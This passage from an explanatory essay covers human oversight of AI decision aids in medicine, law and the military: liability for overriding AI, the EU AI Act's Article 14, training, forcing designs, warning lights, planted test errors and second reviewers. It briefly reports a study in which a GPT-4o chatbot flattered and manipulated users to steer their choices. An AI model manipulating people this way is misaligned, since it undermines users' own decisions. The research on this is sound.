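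Juries were hard on radiologists before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality and jurors can see it for themselves, it is difficult to persuade them that missing it was excusable. An AI alert probably makes persuading them harder, because the radiologist can no longer argue that the abnormality was obvious only in hindsight.

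A follow-up study from March 2026 suggests that jurors also care about how the radiologist worked. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleed on a scan that an AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the alert, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after.

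A second reading takes time, and it may protect the radiologist more than the patient. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, and the physicians in Chanda's study still gave up many correct answers they had already committed to.

These participants read a short description. They didn't hear from lawyers or expert witnesses, and they didn't have to agree on a verdict with other jurors. Most real malpractice cases settle out of court, although lawyers presumably think about juries when they negotiate.

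### Blame for disagreeing, blame for agreeing

These results show that a radiologist can be blamed both for overriding the AI and for agreeing with it. Overriding a correct alert looks worse than missing the bleed without AI, but half the participants still blamed the radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too.

The two risks aren't equal, so a radiologist who cared only about lawsuits would follow every alert. Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI and that patients go through anxiety and extra tests as a result. Neither experiment tested how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and caused a needless biopsy.

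Treatment decisions show a weaker version of the same pattern. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with data from 2023 and 2024 and added Germany, where the opinions of court-appointed medical experts carry great weight. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who got either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

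| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every row, people judged the same dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. For US adults, the difference was 0.42 points for each dose. In the German data, the difference could be due to chance for physicians judging the standard dose and for other adults judging the nonstandard one.

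Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. That seems right, but the results also suggest that doctors are judged less favorably when they disagree with it. The effect is fairly small here, and even doctors who had rejected both the AI's advice and standard care received an average rating above the midpoint of the scale.

Employers and regulators can add to the pressure. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers didn't think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. The same paper describes US doctors who worry that prescribing against the advice of NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk from opioids, could get them flagged as overprescribers. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals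 keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, so any disagreement stays on file.

This makes the signer's job harder in a way that accuracy scores don't measure. A doctor who is fairly sure the AI is wrong may have enough reason to override it, but not enough to persuade a stranger two years later that the override was justified, after the patient has come to harm. Radiologists disagree about who should answer for such errors. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

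### Green's case against oversight rules

Governments often respond to worries about software by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies for government algorithms and argued that they have two flaws. They assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, although research suggests people mostly can't. They also make it easier to adopt a bad system, because the agency and the vendor can point to the human check as a safeguard and blame front-line staff when it fails.

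Two of Green's cases show this. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. In 2020 Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after facial-recognition software matched his photo to images of a shoplifter. The police chief blamed the detectives' work, which was poor, but the department had given them the software.

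Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The best reply is that people's ability to oversee software varies too much for a general conclusion. Nine in ten of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm, but in Wisconsin's Dane County the judge did better than the PSA alone. Green also accepts that human oversight could improve. A human check can be useful even if it catches few wrong predictions, because someone has to hear that a patient lives up several flights of stairs, or decide whether a 19-year-old deserves another chance.

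This reply is a defense of human oversight, but not of rules that assume it works. If ability varies this much between courts, an agency should have to test its own overseers, which is a large part of Green's proposal. Public approval is harder to apply to military systems because officials may have good reasons to keep the details secret.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Green was writing about the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 14 of the final version, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

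- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

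This demands more than a signature. A hospital that gave a doctor 16 seconds per case and punished every override would struggle to argue that the doctor had real authority. But Article 14 doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch, and being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. Even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did much worse when the advice contained errors.

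The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. It covers software that helps judges research and apply the law, and the 2024 version also covered many AI medical devices.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as the software for judges, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, a European patient harmed by a doctor who followed bad software advice has to rely mainly on older law, such as the rules on negligence and defective products.

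## Can training and design supply the skill that is needed?

Training and better design can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but nobody has shown that they enable people to catch a machine's errors reliably. In the most encouraging trial, a warning signal raised doctors' diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points. Other AI models produced the signal, so the doctors may have done better without becoming more skilled. Most ideas for maintaining skills are still proposals.

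### Courses about AI

Some hospitals and armed forces teach their staff about AI in general. Becker's Hospital Review's *How health systems are future-proofing their workforce* describes an "AI 101" course that Stanford Health Care launched across the organization, starting with IT staff. The US Department of Defense's 2020 education strategy sorts people into six groups by what they need to learn, since someone who builds an AI system needs different training from someone who uses its output. Some researchers recommend role-playing games and commissioned fiction to warn officials about trusting a system too much.

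There is little public evidence that such teaching makes anyone better at recognising a wrong recommendation. In one study, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but their education may not be the reason, because the two groups also differed in other ways.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a more practical exercise with 185 second-year medical students who hadn't started their hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose on average, and it rose most among students whose first rankings were poor. But 26 students got worse, compared with 65 who improved.

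Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students didn't reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student can correctly report that the chatbot changed an answer without claiming that it improved the answer. Stronger evidence is that 26 students swapped a better ranking for a worse one soon after a lecture on AI's limits. No group skipped the lecture, so nobody can tell whether the lecture prevented more such mistakes.

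### Does knowing about automation bias reduce it?

Training seems to help with one kind of error. In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants training on automation bias and the mistakes it causes. The training reduced how often people followed an automated aid's wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems that the aid failed to report.

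Training probably helps people catch a wrong recommendation more than a missing one, in part because a wrong recommendation gives them something specific to doubt. A radiologist can remember to question a circle that the software has drawn on a mammogram. Questioning the absence of a circle means searching the whole image as if the software weren't there, and a lecture doesn't make that less tiring to do hundreds of times a week.

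People can also recognise manipulation and still give in to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 US adults planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o. The chatbot sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery, to steer their choices. Participants who had read a briefing about these tactics flagged more of them but weren't clearly better at resisting them. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

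Even after a 20-hour course, the doctors in the earlier Pakistani trial did much worse when the advice contained errors. A general course can teach doctors that models' answers sometimes include made-up facts, but they still need to know enough medicine to notice one in a particular answer.

Information about a particular system may be more useful. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people looked for mines with an automatic detector. When the detector raised many false alarms, people who didn't know this became more willing to report mines, although mines were no more common. People who knew the false-alarm rate hardly changed how readily they reported them. An officer could use a similar figure for a target detector in snow, if someone has measured it.

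Letting trainees experience a system's errors may also help. *Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, cites earlier research in which people who had met a system's errors during training checked its output more carefully afterwards. That doesn't mean they checked it well, but a training course could easily include some real failures of the system its students will use.

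### A traffic light for AI advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial from June 2026, tested a warning at the moment of decision. All 72 doctors in the trial had received at least ten hours of training in using language models. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

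Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also got two kinds of information:

- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, to give them realistic expectations
- a numerical accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light for each case, based on the average judgment of three AI models from different families.

Reviewers graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the extra information added about 15 points in each.

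The gain may also have come partly from the other three cases, because a green light could persuade a doctor to accept good advice. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that the signal protects doctors from errors. The researchers tested the accuracy statement and the lights together, so the trial can't show which helped. It also had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the harm from the errors remained.

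The biggest limitation of the red or green light is that it is itself a machine's judgment and can be wrong. Suppose doctors correct 40% of an AI's errors without the light. With it, they correct 70% of the errors marked red but only 20% of those marked green, because green reassures them. If the light marks 80% of errors red, the doctors correct 60% of all errors. If it marks only 40% red, they correct 40%, the same as without it, and if it marks fewer than that, they correct fewer errors than they would without it.

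A planted error may be unusually easy for other models to spot. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could share a natural mistake and approve it. A signal can also be less accurate in use than in earlier tests. *AI Watchdog* used a model to detect manipulation because it had agreed with the study's script 92% of the time in earlier tests, but agreement was closer to 80% in the experiment itself.

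It is also unclear how much the doctor adds. If three other models can detect most of the bad advice, the software could withhold it or generate new advice before a doctor sees it. The hospital would then need the doctor mainly to catch errors that all the models miss, and the light doesn't help with those.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can instead try to make people think for themselves by adding cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt quick, automatic judgment. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions.

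Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove. The middle column is calculated from the other two, so it is approximate.

| | AI wrong | AI right | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
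| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design were more than three times as likely to be right as those who saw the suggestion immediately. They still did much worse than people who worked without AI. Overall, forcing made almost no difference, because participants also seem to have rejected more good suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off.

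At the rates in the table, forcing improves overall results only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. That estimate is rough because it depends on a gap of about five points between rounded figures, and because people would probably behave differently with a more accurate AI. But it suggests that forcing everyone to think harder about an accurate system could make results worse, unless the errors it prevents are much more serious than those it causes.

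The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment supports forcing in general more than it supports answering first. Everett and colleagues also found no significant overall advantage when doctors answered before consulting a customized GPT-4.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They handled wrong suggestions better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A hospital that chose software by doctors' preference could therefore end up with the version that misled them most.

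Forcing also seemed to give more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't. The difference was clearest when participants had to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When they only had to find the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

Forcing doesn't always work. In *AI Watchdog*, an immediate warning about manipulation cut the share of decisions in which people followed the chatbot's lead from 71.7% to 53.7%. A version that also made people write a reply was no better than no warning. The paper cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental-health emergencies.

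These online participants had little at stake, unlike a doctor with a patient. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. Experts may therefore need less forcing than the meal experiment suggests, but even very experienced radiologists have followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

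### Practice without the machine

Airlines have the most experience with maintaining rarely used skills. The physician Robert Wachter points out in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, that airline pilots have to pass simulator tests every six months. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. This guidance is advisory and doesn't require a fixed number of hours.

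Wachter suggests that medical AI could periodically test or coach its users instead of only giving them answers. He doesn't think every skill is worth saving, and says he can no longer read a map. But AI tools aren't always available, so he wants doctors to maintain the skills they may need to work without them.

Working without AI on some days might not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish endoscopists did nearly half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate on those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice might need to include feedback, as a simulator test does, so that doctors find out what they missed.

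Routine results are a poor way to provide that feedback. A hospital would need about 800 of a doctor's examinations from before and 800 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in that doctor. Using a set of recorded examinations with known answers would be much quicker. Every doctor could assess the same difficult cases, and the hospital could show them their mistakes the same day. The recordings would test whether doctors recognise a growth on video, but not how well they handle the camera.

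Trainees probably need stricter rules than experienced doctors because they are still building the skill. AAMC's article describes teachers who have students solve problems with their laptops closed, or think for themselves before checking AI. At the University of Missouri, students might have to work out which parts of an AI's answer are accurate and which are made up.

A separate AAMC article describes proposed software that asks trainees for their own answer before criticising it. This could be worthwhile even if answering first doesn't improve the immediate decision, because the aim is to improve trainees' later decisions. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare trainees who had used the software with those who hadn't, on unaided cases months later.

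### Planted test errors

Airport security staff search X-ray images for weapons that almost never appear. Some screening machines insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag to keep staff alert and measure their performance. The machine notifies the screener soon afterwards that it was a test.

A hospital could do the same with AI advice. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. If the hospital adds 40 recorded cases with wrong advice, reviewers will see 50 errors in 1,040 cases, almost five times the original rate, with only 4% more work.

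The hospital would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch. If they caught 24 of the 40 planted errors, their true rate would probably be between 45% and 74%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would improve every month. The hospital couldn't measure the rate as quickly from real errors, because it doesn't know which cases are wrong until it follows up the patients.

However, the planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones. If they are too obvious, reviewers will get high scores and false confidence. The best errors to plant would be ones the AI has made, including cancers it failed to mark. The cases should be old, so that a wrong answer can't end up in a current patient's record.

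Frequent tests with planted errors might also make reviewers so suspicious that they reject correct advice, and the harm from this can exceed the benefit of catching more errors. A hospital should therefore include recorded cases with correct advice and count how many of them reviewers get wrong. There doesn't seem to be a published trial of planted errors in routine medical AI, so the benefits of planting them are still hypothetical.

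### What hospitals had adopted by late 2026

In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 US doctors, 81% used AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023 (HIT Consultant, 2026). Safeguards have come later. In *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, Diaz (2026) reported in October that hospitals were adding measures to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

Some known measures involve vetting the software. Banner Health examines every AI tool before its trainees can use it (Dyrda, 2026, *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*). A Duke Health programme evaluates AI and keeps monitoring it in use (Duke University, 2026). Vetting can keep bad tools out of a hospital, but it doesn't give doctors practice at working without AI.

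Hospital leaders were still working out which skills to protect. At a conference that Tanner reported on in November, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked which ones clinicians need to retain and how to train the next generation. Khozam (2026), in *De-skilling, mis-skilling, never-skilling*, argued that Britain's National Health Service should ask whether its staff can work safely without AI as well as whether they are ready to use it. None of these accounts includes evidence that a hospital's measures have improved how well its doctors perform without AI.

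### Caseload and the effort of disagreeing

The number of cases an organization gives each person to check can matter more than the training it provides. Suppose a doctor takes five minutes per case without AI and three with it. In eight hours, the doctor could do 96 cases alone or 160 with AI. If the hospital schedules 120, the doctor has four minutes for each, which leaves an extra minute to look for what the AI missed. The hospital still handles 25% more cases than it would without AI.

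Nobody seems to have tested how many AI-assisted cases a doctor can check well in a day. Heavy workloads and time pressure make automation bias more likely, but a manager can't work out where to set the limit from that alone. A hospital could find out by varying the caseload and measuring how many planted errors its doctors catch.

The effort it takes to disagree with an AI also affects whether people do so. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI assistance, and they were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many systems could easily have this problem. For example, a tired doctor has a reason to accept advice if accepting it takes one click but overriding it means writing a paragraph.

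Telling people that they are accountable may not make up for poor working conditions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and told some that they would have to account for their performance, but telling them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people.

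*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as affecting institutions as well as individuals. For example, a commander who plans more strikes than the staff can review has already assumed that most of the recommendations are right, and better training won't give the reviewers enough time to check them all.

### When a second reviewer helps

Adding a second person may not reduce errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews missed as many problems as individuals did when the automation failed to report them, and were just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Two people who look at the same screen may make the same mistake, or each may expect the other to catch it.

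A second reviewer who can't see the machine's answer or the first reviewer's is more likely to notice something new. The result depends on how disagreements are resolved. Suppose the machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and each reviewer independently catches 60% of its errors and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| Who can override the machine | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain in right answers |
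|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Either of two reviewers | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 18 | 0.4 | 18 |

Letting either of two reviewers override the machine corrects 12 more errors than using a single reviewer, but it also makes about 19 more right answers wrong. Requiring both to agree on an override gives the highest accuracy, although it leaves most of the machine's errors uncorrected. Letting either reviewer override is better if missing an error is more than about 1.6 times as bad as making a right answer wrong.

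When two doctors review a case in a cancer clinic, either should usually be able to order another test. A court might reasonably require more agreement before it detains someone the algorithm would release. Either reviewer of a military target should probably be able to stop a strike, because killing civilians by mistake is usually much worse than delaying an attack on a fixed building.

These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both reviewers always missed the same errors and wrongly changed the same correct answers, the second reviewer would add nothing under either rule.

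### Checking overrides against outcomes

A record of overrides shows how often people disagree with a machine, but judging whether they are right also requires finding out what happened afterwards. For the single reviewer in the table, a complete follow-up would show that 30 of the 49 overrides corrected an error. The hospital could then look for patterns, such as a type of scan on which its doctors are usually wrong to override the machine.

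Override records still omit the errors that the reviewer accepted. There are 20 of those among the other 951 cases, so a random sample of 100 accepted answers would contain only about two. To find them, a hospital has to check many cases in which nobody suspected a problem. It might do better to combine a small random sample with planted errors.

If the record also included each doctor's first answer, a hospital could work out how often its doctors accept good advice and resist bad advice. It could also give each doctor feedback, which most of the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed didn't provide.

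People should record their reasons for accepting or overriding the machine's advice when they make the decision. Pilots in a study by Mosier and colleagues tended to remember seeing evidence that hadn't been there, so someone interviewed weeks later could give a false account of why they trusted the machine. The software could ask for a short reason in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides, so that overriding is no harder than accepting.

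Outcomes are easier to learn in some fields than in others. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious spot was cancer, but courts and armies often never find out whether a decision was right. A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong, so looking for patterns across many cases is more useful than blaming people for single ones. If staff expect punishment for every override that turns out badly, they will probably stop overriding the AI.

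### Do the costs cancel the savings?

The objection to all these measures is that organizations buy AI to save time, and careful oversight takes time. This objection is strong against answering first, because a doctor who makes a full diagnosis before seeing the AI's has already done all the unaided work. The AI can't save any of that time, so it is worth using only if it makes the diagnosis more accurate. A hospital with a long waiting list might reasonably reserve answering first for trainees and for cases where a mistake would be especially harmful.

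A second reviewer for every case can also use up the work that AI saves, but measures that need only a sample use much less of it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI support saved about 48,000 readings among some 53,000 women. Having one more radiologist read a random 5% of those women's mammograms without seeing the AI's output would add about 2,700 readings, less than 6% of the number saved. It would give radiologists regular practice and show the hospital some of what the AI misses.

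The trade-off looks worse when checking takes more time than the AI saved, as it can with a legal brief. But much of that saving came from skipping work the client needed.

Practice without AI is harder to justify to a single employer. The hospital pays for it now, but the benefit may come years later, when the software fails or a former trainee has to work alone elsewhere. A department that considers only its own budget could provide less practice than patients need. Minimum requirements like those for pilots and nuclear operators are one way to prevent this, because they apply to every employer, so those that provide enough practice aren't at a competitive disadvantage.
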